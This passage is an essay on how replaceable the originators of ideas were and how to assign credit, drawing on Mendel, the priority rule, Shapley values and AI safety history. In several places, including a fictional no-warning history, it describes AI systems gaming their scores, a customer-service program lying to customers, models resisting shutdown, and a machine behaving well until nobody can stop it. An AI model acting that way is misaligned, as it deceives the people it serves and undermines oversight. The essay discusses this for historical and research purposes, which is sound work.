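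The First World War split science in this way. Clancy describes work by the economists Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, who found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. They translated paper titles into English and compared each one with the five most similar titles from its own side and from the enemy's. Before 1914, an American paper was about as close to work from Germany and its allies as to other American work. The two sides' work then grew less similar in each year of the war, as their scientists drifted towards different subjects.

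This shows that researchers' choice of problems depends heavily on what they have been reading. It doesn't quite show that one side failed to make the other's discoveries, because titles give only the topic, and four or five years is a short time to wait for any particular result.

Soviet mathematics stayed partly separate for much longer. In the 1930s Andrei Kolmogorov began producing important results on probability, and over the next four decades he built a school in Moscow. One of his students, Vladimir Arnold, solved one of David Hilbert's problems and founded a new branch of geometry. Clancy quotes the economists Borjas and Doran, who found that American mathematicians did much less in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. When the border opened, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years.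 He had already asked everyone in America who might know, but Soviet scientists had worked on such problems a great deal.

Suppose two communities had no contact for 40 years and one of them produced ideas at a steady pace. By the formula, if the other had a 2–3% chance of finding each idea each year, 58–69% of the ideas would still be unknown there at the end. At 10% a year, only 23% would still be unknown. The Diaconis story fits either rate, since many ideas would remain unknown under both.

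Borjas and Doran also found that the arrival of Soviet mathematics did not obviously change how many papers American mathematicians wrote or how often others cited them. Perhaps the best Soviet ideas had already crossed the border, which was never completely closed. Or perhaps the Americans had found the important ones themselves, as the higher rediscovery rate for important ideas would predict. As a test, Clancy suggests taking the hundred most-cited Soviet papers that never left the country and looking for American equivalents. That would give a rediscovery rate for important ideas that is almost free of forestalled discovery.

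AI safety also had a partial separation between groups, though no government imposed it. Until about 2014, most engineers who trained programs did not read the small group of people who wrote about the dangers of very capable machines. Both groups came across specification gaming, but the warning is known only from the second group, apart from Wiener's. This natural experiment is weak evidence that the warning would have been delayed longer than the discovery of specification gaming.

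### Instrumental convergence

Yudkowsky stated the warning about machines in 2001, and Bostrom's 2014 book made the argument widely known, so the useful window is about 13 years. Omohundro is the only other independent source, with a weight of 0.7. If we remove Yudkowsky and use the same starting belief as in the worked example, a is 1.7, b is 23 and the median wait is about 12 years. If we start instead from 0.03 a year, the rate for ordinary research, the median wait is about 23 years.

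Growth of the field hardly shortens these figures. If the number of people thinking about AI risk grew by 10% or 30% a year from 2001, the estimate is about 11 years in both cases, against 12 without growth. Most of the looking would have happened towards the end of the window, so the rate in 2001 must have been lower than the average. Growth had a large effect in the earlier example because that example fixed the starting rate in advance.

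Omohundro's September 2007 talk gives a shorter delay. If he would have given it anyway, which is about 70% likely on that weight, the warning would have been delayed by at most six years. A fair range is therefore 6 to 23 years. The lower half seems more likely, because it rests on an actual event, whereas the 23 comes mostly from a pessimistic starting belief.

For the general claim without the warning, the 2005 work on empowerment also counts, with a weight of 1. The formula then gives a delay of about 7 years with the higher starting rate and 14 with the lower one. The direct estimate is 4 years if the Hertfordshire researchers had nearly stated the claim, and 6 if they hadn't.

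Removing Omohundro instead does not delay the statement of the idea. Removing both men gives a median wait of 23 years with the higher starting rate and 46 with the lower. These figures mostly reflect the starting beliefs, and 46 years is probably too long, because engineers would presumably have noticed language models resisting shutdown at some point and asked why.

### Specification gaming

For single observed cases, the delay is close to zero. Lehman and colleagues published more than fifteen cases from one research community, spread over roughly 24 years. If we remove one discoverer and count fifteen others, the formula gives a median wait of about a year and a half. The real wait must have been much shorter, because most cases went unrecorded. With the coding assistants of 2025, the wait would have been days.

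The rule that rewarding people for a measure makes it less reliable would have appeared at most a year later if any one of Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell had not published it.

The estimate is less certain for the general claim about learning systems. Without *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the field would have waited 21 months for the evolution researchers' collection. But if that collection had been only a set of funny stories without the safety papers, the field would have waited until the language-model experiments of 2020. The delay would therefore have been about two to four years.

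After Wiener's 1960 article, the next known source of the warning is Yudkowsky in 2001, 41 years later, with a weight of 0.7. Taking 1960 to 2020 as the window, the formula gives a median wait of about 35 years, or 47 from the lower starting rate. The language models of the 2020s would probably have made people face the question anyway, so about 60 years is a sensible upper limit. All of these figures rest on a single later arrival. They also assume a constant rate, but computers went from filling rooms to fitting in pockets over this period, so the chance of rediscovery was surely much lower in 1965 than in 1995.

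The range of 35 to 60 years is wide, but it does not overlap with the range for any other part of the idea. If the first person to see a program cheat had missed it, another engineer would have noticed the behavior within months. Without Wiener, his warning might not have been made until programs were already cheating customers.

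## Whether an earlier arrival changed anything

Without Norbert Wiener, the warning about machines that pursue a badly written purpose might have come 35 to 60 years later. That would make him hard to replace, but his article would still have made no difference if nobody acted on the warning during those years.

### From a delay to a loss

The simplest estimate of an originator's counterfactual importance multiplies two numbers. If having the idea is worth v a year, and the world would have gone without it for another D years, the importance is

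I = v × D.

Suppose a testing method saves software companies $2 million a year. If someone else would have found it three years later, its discoverer saved them $6 million. Later savings don't count because the companies would have had the method by then anyway.

When the delay is uncertain, D should be the average of the possible delays rather than the median, because a small chance of a very long wait adds a lot to the expected loss. In the previous section's example, three independent rediscoveries in 12 years gave a median wait of about 4 years. The average under the same assumptions is b / (a − 1), or 22 / 3, which is about 7 years. For an idea that nobody rediscovered, the average is infinite, so somebody has to judge the longest it could have taken to turn up anyway. A limit of 30 years gives an average wait of 19 years, and a limit of 60 years gives 29.

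The formula also assumes that each year of having the idea is equally valuable and that other discoveries don't depend on it. Either assumption could be wrong in AI safety.

Suppose a city will finish a bridge in 2030, and in 2026 an engineer points out a flaw that would cost $100 million if nobody fixed it. The repair takes two years, so the city needs to hear about the flaw by 2028. The engineer's report was worth nothing if a colleague would have noticed the flaw a year later, but it was worth $100 million if the colleague would have needed three years, or even twenty.

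If somebody else has a 10% chance of noticing each year, they have a 19% chance of noticing within the two spare years, and the engineer's report is worth $81 million on average. At 3% a year it is worth $94 million. The median wait is more than three times as long at the lower rate, but the report's value is only about a sixth higher. So when there is a deadline, knowing how much time there was to spare matters more than knowing the exact delay. For AI safety, the deadline might be the day when people start to rely on a system they can no longer correct, and nobody knows when that is.

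As in the earlier objection to Wentworth's second premise, a delay costs more than the formula gives when other discoveries have to wait for this one. Suppose there are four ideas, each worth $10 million a year, and people can find each one only two years after the one before. Delaying the first idea from year 0 to year 3 delays all four, so it costs $120 million instead of $30 million. But if the fourth idea also needs computers that nobody will build until year 10, it has to wait for them whether the third idea arrives on time or three years late, and the loss falls to $90 million.

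Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) combines a chain with a deadline by asking what would happen if all progress came a year early. The answer depends on what ends human history. Suppose the quality of life over the next four years would be 10, 11, 12 and 13, and then an asteroid hits. If progress came a year early, those years would be 11, 12, 13 and 14, and the total would rise from 46 to 50. But if the end comes from a weapon that people invent just after reaching 13, the weapon also comes a year early. People then get only 11, 12 and 13, and the total falls to 36 because they lose the year at 10 without gaining one at 14.

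A warning about powerful machines may lead some readers to prepare for them and others to build them. If a warning comes five years earlier and brings the machines forward by two years, people gain three years to prepare, but if it brings the machines forward by six years, they lose one. Forethought uses the term "differential progress" for advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, and the value of an early warning depends on how far it advances preparation relative to the machines.

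### Mendel's thirty-four years

In 1866 Gregor Mendel published a report on his experiments with peas. It went largely unnoticed until 1900, when the botanists Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each claimed to have rediscovered his law independently (Mueller Wille 2018). If they were right, genetics would have begun in 1900 without Mendel. In that case, he stated the idea 34 years earlier but people acted on it no sooner than they would have otherwise, so D in the formula is zero.

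Botanists could have found the paper, since several publications mentioned it during those 34 years, but nobody understood its main point, according to *Johann Gregor Mendel*, an account of his work. Wilhelm Focke's 1881 book on plant hybrids mentions Mendel about 18 times, though Focke didn't take him very seriously. Charles Darwin owned a copy of the book and apparently passed it on to a colleague without reading the part about Mendel. Someone who counted citations would have wrongly concluded that the idea was in circulation.

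Whether Mendel made no difference depends on how independent the three botanists were. *1900*, from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, tells the usual story, in which they did not know of one another and were startled to find Mendel's paper when they checked the literature. But Correns had come across Mendel's paper in 1896, according to *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel’s birth* (2022). De Vries published first and mentioned Mendel in a footnote, and he may not have been truthful about how much he had learned from Mendel. Tschermak hurried out a summary of his own work after de Vries and Correns had sent him theirs.

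Correns would score between 0.3 and 0.7 on the scale of independence, and de Vries perhaps 0.7. Mendel's paper may therefore have helped bring about the rediscovery of 1900 a few years sooner. That would still be a much smaller contribution than the 34 years between the paper and the rediscovery suggest.

### Were the early warnings in the same position?

Wiener's warning looks much like Mendel's paper. The warning appeared in a leading journal and drew a reply within the year, but nobody is known to have built a research programme on it for the next four decades. Turing's and Good's remarks about controlling machines seem to have had as little effect at the time. Like Mendel's paper, though, Good's remark was available to quote when other people took up the subject.

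Yudkowsky's warning of 2001 is a harder case, because a small circle kept discussing it. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech collected some early figures, including a 2017 estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe, and a 2018 tally of about $9 million in spending. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) put the number at about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them in technical research. One reader thought this was too low because it left out dozens of organisations that do some safety work. On either count, most of the uptake came more than 15 years after the warning.

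Without Yudkowsky, Omohundro's talk would have supplied the warning by 2007, a delay of six years. But if few people outside the circle acted on the warning until Bostrom's book came out in 2014, and Bostrom could have written it from Omohundro's papers alone, the delay would have made almost no difference.

Yudkowsky's earlier arrival may instead have changed what followed. His circle commented on Omohundro's paper and argued about the idea for years, and without them Omohundro might have had few readers. Bostrom might then have written a different book, or none. In that case, most of Yudkowsky's importance would come from gathering those people, and counting how many times others reached the idea wouldn't show how replaceable he was in that role.

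### A world in which nobody raises the alarm

In 2025 the AI safety researcher David Manheim wrote a fictional history of a world without the warning. In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom or to the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become worried, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. People still build large neural networks, but some years later, and nobody talks about general intelligence.

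Around 2021, cloud companies begin to sell language models as routine infrastructure. They don't train the models on people's preferences because that would be expensive, and they leave customers to deal with bad output. In 2025, a telephone company scores its customer-service program on how many tickets it closes per minute. The program learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. The company apologises, and software firms sell it dashboards for monitoring the program. A hospital chain discovers that nurses are copying jargon they don't fully understand from discharge plans written by another program, so it makes everyone use a template.

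In 2026 somebody publishes the equivalent of Krakovna's list, but readers treat it as a set of faults to patch. A program that looks after warehouse robots learns to put off maintenance until just after a reporting period ends. A few laboratories then fund research on better objectives, because breakdowns cost money.

Meanwhile companies have discovered that much larger models work much better. Hardware has improved, so a model as big as GPT-4 costs several million dollars instead of a hundred million, and companies scale up quickly. By 2028 programs make many of the decisions in logistics, finance and operations. People finally see safety as urgent, but by then it is probably too late.

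The engineers in this story discover individual cases of specification gaming (level 1) almost as early as real engineers did, and by 2026 some of them suspect the general claim (level 2). They eventually develop preference learning, which fits Christiano's view that somebody would have done it sooner or later. But they lack the argument that much more capable systems would be dangerous (level 3). By Manheim's reasoning, powerful systems arrive a few years later than in our world, but the warning is delayed even longer, so people have less time to prepare.

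Manheim wrote that none of this is evidence. The outcome of his scenario also depends heavily on his assumptions, because he removes everybody who might have raised the alarm. Russell had co-written the 1999 paper on bugs in reward shaping, so he had his own route to the subject and might have worried even without Yudkowsky. The scenario shows what the warning as a whole might have been worth, which is more than any one person contributed.

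One commenter's best guess was that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would have looked much like ours by 2025, with AI progress perhaps six months to a year behind. Thinking machines were already a standard topic in introductory philosophy classes, robots took over in plenty of science fiction, and the chess computer Deep Blue had been a major cultural event. Yudkowsky had helped connect founders with funders, but many people were pursuing similar opportunities, and others would have made such connections a little later.

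Manheim replied that people who argue this way treat technology as predetermined. He pointed out that solar power languished for a couple of decades despite being available, and that Microsoft and Facebook might not have focused on language models if they had led the field. He also thought companies whose founders worried about safety had behaved very differently from the rest.

The two disagree mostly about how fast AI would have progressed. The commenter also thought there would have been less attention to the possibility of disaster and less work on alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend). On that view, the early writers shortened the time to prepare by at most a year but prompted a good deal of preparation.

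Other people think the safety community's ideas sped up AI much more. In another discussion, a participant said that these ideas played a substantial part in the founding of the three leading laboratories and probably had a "quite large" effect on when powerful AI would arrive. Someone who had heard part of an earlier conversation had taken this to mean perhaps more than a decade. If that is right, the early warning may have brought powerful AI forward by more time than it gave people to prepare.

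Another commenter suggested that harm to the public could have replaced the warning. If companion chatbots had driven some users to suicide, governments might have started to ask what values the chatbots had. The commenter thought this unlikely because people had done so little about Meta's chatbots. That is a fair reason to doubt that even a public failure leads people to the general lesson.

The same commenter pointed out that anyone capable of seeing the risks independently has probably encountered Yudkowsky's version by now, so we can't tell how many people could have replaced him, however much we search. Manheim's story assumes that there were no such forestalled discoveries.

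### Research that other people were doing anyway

If nobody had given the warning, researchers with other aims might still have done much of the work that it later prompted. Leech's essay argues that they were already doing a lot of it. Some research that makes AI more useful also makes it safer. For example, a system that breaks down when its input is slightly noisy is both less useful and more dangerous. Some research on the safety of present systems should also help with much more capable ones.

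Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at between 84,000 and 103,000. To estimate what share of their work was relevant to the long-term problem, he used the formula

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that aims at short-term safety. CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety.

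Suppose, with invented values, that C is 80%, S is 5%, and CS and SL are each 10%. Then SR is 0.8% + 0.5%, or 1.3%. Of 90,000 academics, that is 1,170 people. Leech assumed that their work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, so they are equivalent to 234 people working directly on it. A roundup of the safety community's work in 2019 included about 110 researchers.

Leech claimed only that the two contributions were of at least the same order of magnitude, and he warned readers not to trust his model's averages. SL multiplies both halves of the formula, so if it is 1% instead of 10%, the 234 people become 23. His critics also disagree with him most about SL, that is, about whether short-term safety work carries over to the long-term problem.

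As a check, he listed academic results that had turned out to be relevant to alignment, including TAMER (2009) and the Hertfordshire work on empowerment (2005). These two are good evidence about a world without the warning, because the researchers were pursuing other questions. The headcount is weaker evidence, since by 2020 some academics had chosen their topics because of the warning.

One commenter put the chance that Leech was roughly right at about 30%. They thought that alignment needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else won't help much with the core problems. They guessed that the safety community had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. If the community had 100 full-time researchers, academia's 30% would equal the work of 43 more. The 1,170 academics in the example above would then be about 96% less effective per person than safety researchers,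 instead of 80%.

The same person pointed out that Leech had listed nine academic results from two decades and had then named two from the safety community in 2019, including the paper on mesa-optimisers, that seemed more significant to him. Leech answered that he had listed only what he happened to know about.

A different objection is that safety may need several things at once. If a system needs both robustness and the right goals, thousands of people working on robustness can't make up for a shortage of people working on goals. Another commenter wondered what share of useful work researchers lose when they don't know why a topic matters for safety, and could not rule out either 10% or 98%.

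The economic argument for Leech's side is better than the headcount. The researcher Ben Garfinkel gives the example of a house-cleaning robot. If its makers reward it only for removing dust, it may throw out dusty valuables or rip open a couch cushion to reach the dust inside. Nobody would buy that robot, so a company has to solve part of the alignment problem before it can sell one.

But this incentive covers the failures that customers notice. Leech wrote that ordinary legal liability discourages all harms short of a threat to humanity's existence, but he conceded that the incentive may not grow in proportion to the largest harms. A machine that behaves well until nobody can stop it would pass every test a customer is likely to apply. So Leech's argument makes the people who invented technical tools look more replaceable than the people who gave the warning.

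The answer also depends on when powerful AI arrives. He noted that if it is close, academia may be too slow to matter, but if it is a century away, even a very inefficient academia would contribute a great deal.

### What a list of rediscoveries leaves out

Anyone who has estimated a delay should ask four more questions before calling an originator important. Mendel's case helps with each of them.

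1. Did the idea arrive when people could use it? In the 1890s the English biologist William Bateson was already studying inherited differences that come in distinct kinds. According to *The Rediscovery of Mendel's Laws of Heredity*, he was therefore thinking about separate units of inheritance when he read Mendel's paper. For a warning, the evaluator should also look for the last date on which it would have helped.

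2. Did the early statement contain the part that people later used? Mendel wanted a law for "the formation and development of hybrids". The laws of inheritance that students now learn under his name were formulated by the three botanists of 1900, according to *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel’s birth*, although NHGRI's version is that he had already spelled them out in detail. In AI safety, a list of misbehaving programs may omit the reason to expect worse from more capable ones.

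3. Who read it, and what could they do about it? Mendel wrote letters to Carl Nägeli, the leading expert on natural hybrids. *The Full Breadth of Mendel’s Genetics* describes Nägeli as the person best able to see why the pea results mattered, but the paper stayed obscure all the same. Wiener reached Arthur Samuel, who could build a learning machine and thought the warning was mistaken.

4. Which people and organisations carried the idea, and would they have existed without its originator? Bateson found Mendel through a reprint of de Vries's paper, and it was Bateson who promoted the work to wide acclaim, as ASCB's *The “Lost” Paper of Gregor Mendel* tells it. An evaluator who removes Yudkowsky has to decide whether to remove his institute as well, along with the introductions he made between founders and funders.

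## Who deserves credit when an idea was found more than once

An evaluator who knows how much an originator changed still has to decide how much credit they deserve, and people use "credit" to mean at least three things. It can be recognition for having done the work, a share of responsibility for its consequences, or evidence about whom to fund next.

Suppose Asha and Ben independently discover a fault that makes a common medical pump give the wrong dose. Asha spent three years studying the pumps, which nobody else thought worth studying when she started. Ben's laboratory and a dozen others had just bought a new kind of scanner, and the fault showed up in his first images. Ben published in April, and hospitals read his paper and repaired their pumps. Asha's paper came out in May.

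If recognition is for finding the fault unaided, Asha and Ben deserve it equally. Ben deserves the credit for the repairs, because the hospitals acted on his paper. But a funder with only one grant should probably choose Asha, because she found a problem that others had overlooked, whereas a dozen laboratories could do whatever Ben does next with his scanner.

### The race for recognition

Scientists would give Ben all the prestige and Asha none, because under the priority rule the prestige for a discovery belongs to whoever made it first. In 1957 Merton asked why otherwise reserved scientists fought so bitterly over who was first. According to *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021), his answer was that scientists think of a discovery as property, so a discoverer feels robbed when the prestige goes to someone else.

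The philosopher Michael Strevens defended the priority rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). As he defines it, the rule rewards scientists for what they achieve, regardless of effort or talent, and counts only the first discovery as an achievement. He argued that the rule benefits society by influencing which projects scientists choose to join, even though it seems harsh on someone who finishes a week late.

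For example, suppose 100 scientists can choose between two research programmes pursuing the same result. With figures from Rubin and Schneider's model, a programme with n members succeeds with probability n/(n + 10) if it is the more promising one and n/(n + 50) if it is the other. Suppose also that the members of the winning programme share the prize equally, and that if both programmes succeed, each is equally likely to have been first.

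If everyone joins the more promising programme, it has a 91% chance of success and each member can expect 0.91% of the prize. Someone who leaves to work alone on the other programme has only a 2% chance of success but wouldn't have to share the prize, so they can expect 1.07% of it. People will therefore keep leaving until about ten work on the less promising programme, which raises the chance that somebody succeeds from 90.9% to 91.7%. The best possible split, 70 and 30, would give 92.2%.

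So the priority rule spreads people out in this example, though not far enough. If every successful programme earned a full prize, first or not, the same calculation would give exactly 70 and 30. With other figures the priority rule can do better. Strevens's argument is a good reason to reward success, but whether runners-up should get nothing depends on the details.

Rubin and Schneider object that Strevens treats the scientific community as if it awarded prestige collectively, when in practice each scientist credits whoever they happen to hear about first. Students learn the "Schelling model" of how neighbourhoods become segregated, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. James Sakoda had published a more general model one issue earlier in the same journal as Schelling, and it went back to his dissertation twenty years before. But Schelling wrote a popular book whose readers could try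 the model on a table top. Hardly anyone noticed when Grete Hermann found a flaw in a famous proof about quantum mechanics in 1935, and John Bell got the prestige when he found the same flaw in 1964.

Rubin and Schneider simulated how credit spreads through networks of 100 scientists. Two scientists make the same discovery, and everyone else credits whichever discoverer's news reaches them first. A discoverer wins the prestige if two thirds of the network credits them. Scientists who had been in the network longer had more connections and won more often. Rubin and Schneider then added a social group that had entered science later. Members of the established group won 42.3% of their contests with the newcomers, lost 16.7%, and tied the rest, although the model included no difference in skill and no prejudice.

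This advantage soon disappeared if the two groups became equal in size. The advantage could last indefinitely if the newcomers remained a tenth of the population and people strongly preferred to connect with their own group. The simulated scientists also drifted away from the best split between research programmes once they considered how likely they were to get credit.

The percentages come from an invented network, so they don't measure bias in any real field. But a similar bias could easily arise in AI safety. Someone who follows the field's forums will probably hear about an insider's version of an idea before they hear about the Hertfordshire work on empowerment or the 2021 paper on dictionary learning.

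The rule also has drawbacks that Strevens's argument leaves out. In *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017), Romero objects that the argument relies on strong assumptions about whether findings will hold up when others repeat the work. Scientific American has published an argument that the rule may undermine teamwork, at a time when teams produce the most influential research. Scientists sometimes soften the rule, for example when a journal prints two very similar papers back to back so that their authors can share the credit.

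### Does being replaceable lower what someone deserves?

It isn't obvious whether Ben should get less recognition once we learn that Asha was a month behind him. In *Leading The Parade*, Wentworth claims that many celebrated researchers were only slightly ahead of everyone else. People discussing the essay argued about a similar case, in which Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus.

The argument for reducing credit is that rewards should encourage work nobody else would have done. One participant suggested giving Newton and Leibniz half the credit each for calculus. It would be better to estimate how many people would have worked it out within some period and divide the credit by that number.

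Another participant thought it wrong to penalise people for rivals they couldn't have known about. Someone may make a heroic effort on an important problem that looks neglected, and then learn that a stranger was doing the same. Shannon's way of working would have been just as admirable if there had been several more people like him in the twentieth century.

If being replaceable reduces praise, it should also reduce blame. A company could then excuse itself for building a dangerous AI system by saying that a rival would have built it anyway. One participant thought AI companies reasoned this way, and wanted to hold them responsible for the risks they actually took.

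The case against reducing Ben's credit seems stronger for recognition. He did the same work whether or not Asha existed. Without him, patients would have been safe a month later because of her, so he made less difference to them, but that bears on his responsibility. Her discovery should lower his recognition only if it shows that the fault was easier to find than people had thought.

### Simultaneous invention in patent law

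American judges face this last question when they decide whether an invention was obvious. Scientists can share credit, but, as INSEAD Knowledge points out, the patent system rewards only one team. Judges can also deny everyone a patent if the invention would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field.

Almost anything can look obvious in hindsight, so judges also consider what happened at the time. They ask whether people had long felt a need for the invention, whether others had tried and failed, and whether competitors copied it. They may also ask whether someone else independently invented nearly the same thing at about the same time.

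The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears American patent cases, has been cautious about treating near-simultaneous invention as evidence that an invention was obvious. In *Ecolochem v. Southern California Edison* (2000), it repeated an earlier ruling that near-simultaneous invention by equally talented people "may or may not be an indication of obviousness", depending on all the circumstances. According to Patently-O (2008), a patent law blog, the court discussed and applied this factor much less often than the other factors for judging obviousness.

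Near-simultaneous invention helped defeat a patent in a 2010 case, *Martin v. Alliance*, about machines that separate stacks of cardboard. According to *Last Month at the Federal Circuit*, a newsletter from the law firm Finnegan, the patented machine differed very little from earlier designs, and another company had built a similar one at nearly the same time. The judges therefore already had strong evidence against the patent, and the second machine added to it.

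An idea that two people found independently may still have been hard to find, because both may be exceptional. Suppose three engineers work on a problem and two of them solve it within a year. The solution was probably obvious to people like them. If 2,000 engineers work on it and only two solve it in that time, the problem was hard, but each of the two was easy to replace, since the other would have solved it without much delay.

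Yudkowsky and Omohundro's agreement about instrumental convergence doesn't show that the idea was obvious, because nobody knows how many people thought about intelligent machines before 2007 and missed it. At least one capable person, Arthur Samuel, missed the danger of specification gaming even after reading Wiener's warning, which he rejected.

### When either discoverer would have been enough

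Now suppose Asha's and Ben's papers had reached the hospitals on the same morning, and either one would have been enough to get the pumps repaired. Without Ben's paper, the hospitals would have acted on Asha's, so he made no difference, and by the same reasoning neither did she. It seems to follow that nobody was responsible for the repairs, although without either paper patients would have gone on getting the wrong dose.

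The problem doesn't depend on exact timing. Suppose Ben finds the fault now, Asha would find it in three years, and without either of them it would come to light in ten. Removing only Ben would make patients wait three more years, and removing only Asha would make no difference. These delays add up to three years, but together Ben and Asha saved patients ten.

One proposed repair is the Shapley value. It assumes that the people involved join one at a time, and gives each person the average of what they add on joining, taken over every possible order. If Ben joins first, he adds ten years and Asha then adds nothing. If Asha joins first, she adds seven years and Ben adds the remaining three. Ben's share is therefore (10 + 3)/2 = 6.5 years and Asha's is (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 years, which together make ten.

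Supporters of Shapley values in the discussion of Wentworth's essay liked that the shares always add up to the total and that equal contributors get equal shares. Omohundro is in Asha's position, since removing him alone would not delay the warning about instrumental convergence. A Shapley calculation would still give him a share, though a smaller one if he learned some of the idea from Yudkowsky's circle.

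Critics said that there was no good reason to give every order equal weight, and one doubted that a correct notion of credit exists at all. A supporter conceded that counting several people as one participant changes the result. If three people could each have supplied an idea alone, each gets a third of the credit. If two of them set up an institute and we count it as one participant, the institute gets half and the other person's share rises to half, although nobody's contribution to the idea has changed. An evaluator would likewise have to choose whether to count Yudkowsky and the people around him as one participant or several.

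It is also unclear whom to include when dividing credit. If five people could have invented calculus, splitting the credit equally among them gives Newton and Leibniz a fifth each, but it also gives a fifth to each of the three who never invented it.

Shapley values are also a poor guide to deciding what to work on. Suppose nine people are working on a project worth 100 that any one of them could finish alone. A tenth who joins adds nothing, yet gets a share of 10. If she worked instead on a project worth 5 that nobody else would do, her share would be only 5, but the world would be better off. So it makes more sense to use Shapley values for dividing responsibility afterwards, and to choose projects by how much difference one's own work would make.

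### Leading the parade

In his essay, Wentworth compared many famous researchers to the person waving a stick at the front of a parade. He guessed that if the leader turned down a side street, the others would be briefly confused and then continue along the planned route. He thought that Newton was in this position with calculus and that Shannon probably wasn't.

Wentworth mostly looked for two signs that a discovery would have happened anyway. Either somebody else had made it earlier or at about the same time, or it came soon after new data or a new instrument made it possible. He thought most major discoveries showed at least one of these signs, and concluded that status is a terrible proxy for counterfactual impact. He also thought making a discovery ten years early might be close to the best anyone has done.

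A funder who accepts this should pay less attention to fame. Wentworth's example was Bell Labs, where Shannon worked. Someone who copies its management methods because of its success may only learn how to reach the same results slightly sooner, unless those methods helped Shannon. Wentworth wanted somebody to compile a long list of discoveries and sort it by how long each would have been delayed without its discoverer. Potter has done part of this by counting other attempts at about 190 inventions.

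Several replies questioned how much it proves that Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus. One participant doubted that more than about five people alive at the time could have done so, and thought only Darwin and Wallace were close to natural selection, because nobody else published on it in the year and a half between their joint announcement and *On the Origin of Species*. That is weak evidence, since the announcement may have kept others from publishing. According to Dynomight's *Winner take all science*, Matthew and Wells had also already had similar ideas that went unappreciated.

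It still matters when only a few people found an idea. Leibniz would have given us calculus without Newton, but without either of them it would have had to wait for a third person, and nobody knows how far behind that person was. One participant argued that news of new mathematics took months or years to spread, so the third person was probably at least that far behind.

Others thought that whoever finds a solution first can affect which of several solutions a field adopts. Several substances raise the octane rating of petrol, for example, and if the industry had settled on one without lead, it could have prevented a lot of brain damage. Wentworth agreed that this could be a way to have a large effect, and asked for examples of people who had done it on purpose. In AI safety, the first version of an idea could have this influence by settling which method laboratories build on, as the 2017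 preference paper may have done.

Another objection was that the advice doesn't help researchers who are realistic about their chances. Only a few people can win a crowded race, so someone who wants status should already prefer less crowded ones. Wentworth accepted most of this but said he had a different use in mind. Someone studying past discoveries for patterns worth copying needs to filter out discoveries that would have happened anyway.

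Funders are in much the same position as Wentworth's historian, but they can also consider what else the person has done. One participant suggested comparing a researcher's greatest achievement with their other discoveries, because luck is less likely to explain several original results than one. By that test, Newton and Leibniz both look exceptional, even though each was replaceable for calculus. A funder could likewise ask what Asha and Ben had each found before the pumps.

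### If everyone stands aside

If every researcher leaves the problems that somebody else is likely to solve, nobody will solve them.

Suppose ten researchers are working on a problem worth 100, and each has a 10% chance of solving it. The tenth adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.9, to the expected value. On a neglected problem worth 50, with the same chance of success, she would add 5, so she should move. But if all ten make this calculation at the same time, they all leave, and nobody works on the more important problem. The total expected value falls from about 65 to 33.

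If they decide one at a time, knowing what the others have done, two will leave and eight will stay, because the eighth adds 4.8 by staying and only 4.1 by moving. The total is then about 66.5. In this example, spreading out well gains very little over everyone staying, but everyone leaving at once loses half the value.

The objection therefore applies to leaving every problem that others could solve, but not to choosing the work where one would add most given what everyone else is doing. Choosing that way requires up-to-date information about other people's work, and researchers are often wrong about it. The structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey greatly overestimated the risk that a rival would publish first. One participant in the discussion made the opposite mistake, publishing a paper they thought nobody else would have written. Within two years, somebody else had independently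 produced the same idea and figures.

The delay estimates for AI safety ideas also assume that everybody else kept working. So they don't show what would have happened if Omohundro had read such an estimate in 2006 and left the question to others. When only a dozen people are thinking about a problem, each one who leaves takes away a large part of the effort. Merton also argued that people are more likely to notice a repeated idea, which is another reason for some of them to stay.

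### Giving credit in writing about AI safety

Writers on AI safety can avoid many of these disputes by describing who did what. They should cite the earliest source they have found and call it that instead of "the first", since someone may find an older one.

A citation may not be enough to correct the record. Biologists distinguish between the immediate cause of an animal's behaviour and the evolutionary reason for it, and usually credit the distinction to Ernst Mayr's work in the 1960s. Rubin and Schneider point out that a 2011 review cited an article from the 1930s that had already made the distinction, but still called it "Mayr's distinction". A writer who wants the earlier person to be recognised should name them in the text whenever the idea comes up.

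It also helps to say which level of the idea each person reached. Karl Sims reported programs exploiting a badly chosen score, and Wiener explained why a machine that did this could be dangerous. Calling either of them "the discoverer of specification gaming" would give him credit for the other's contribution.

A sentence that credits several people with an idea should also mention any known influence between them. For instrumental convergence, a writer could say that Yudkowsky stated the general claim and the warning in 2001, that Omohundro reached both in 2007, perhaps on his own, and that Bostrom, who credits Omohundro in a footnote, named and refined the idea in 2012. "Perhaps" is needed because nobody has shown whether Omohundro had read Yudkowsky's 2001 document.

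Writers should call a discovery independent only if they have checked that it was, and otherwise say they don't know. Many of the people involved are still alive and can be asked what they had read and when. Writers should publish the dated answers along with any old emails or drafts that support them, because memories of a discovery can change, as Kuhn's seems to have.
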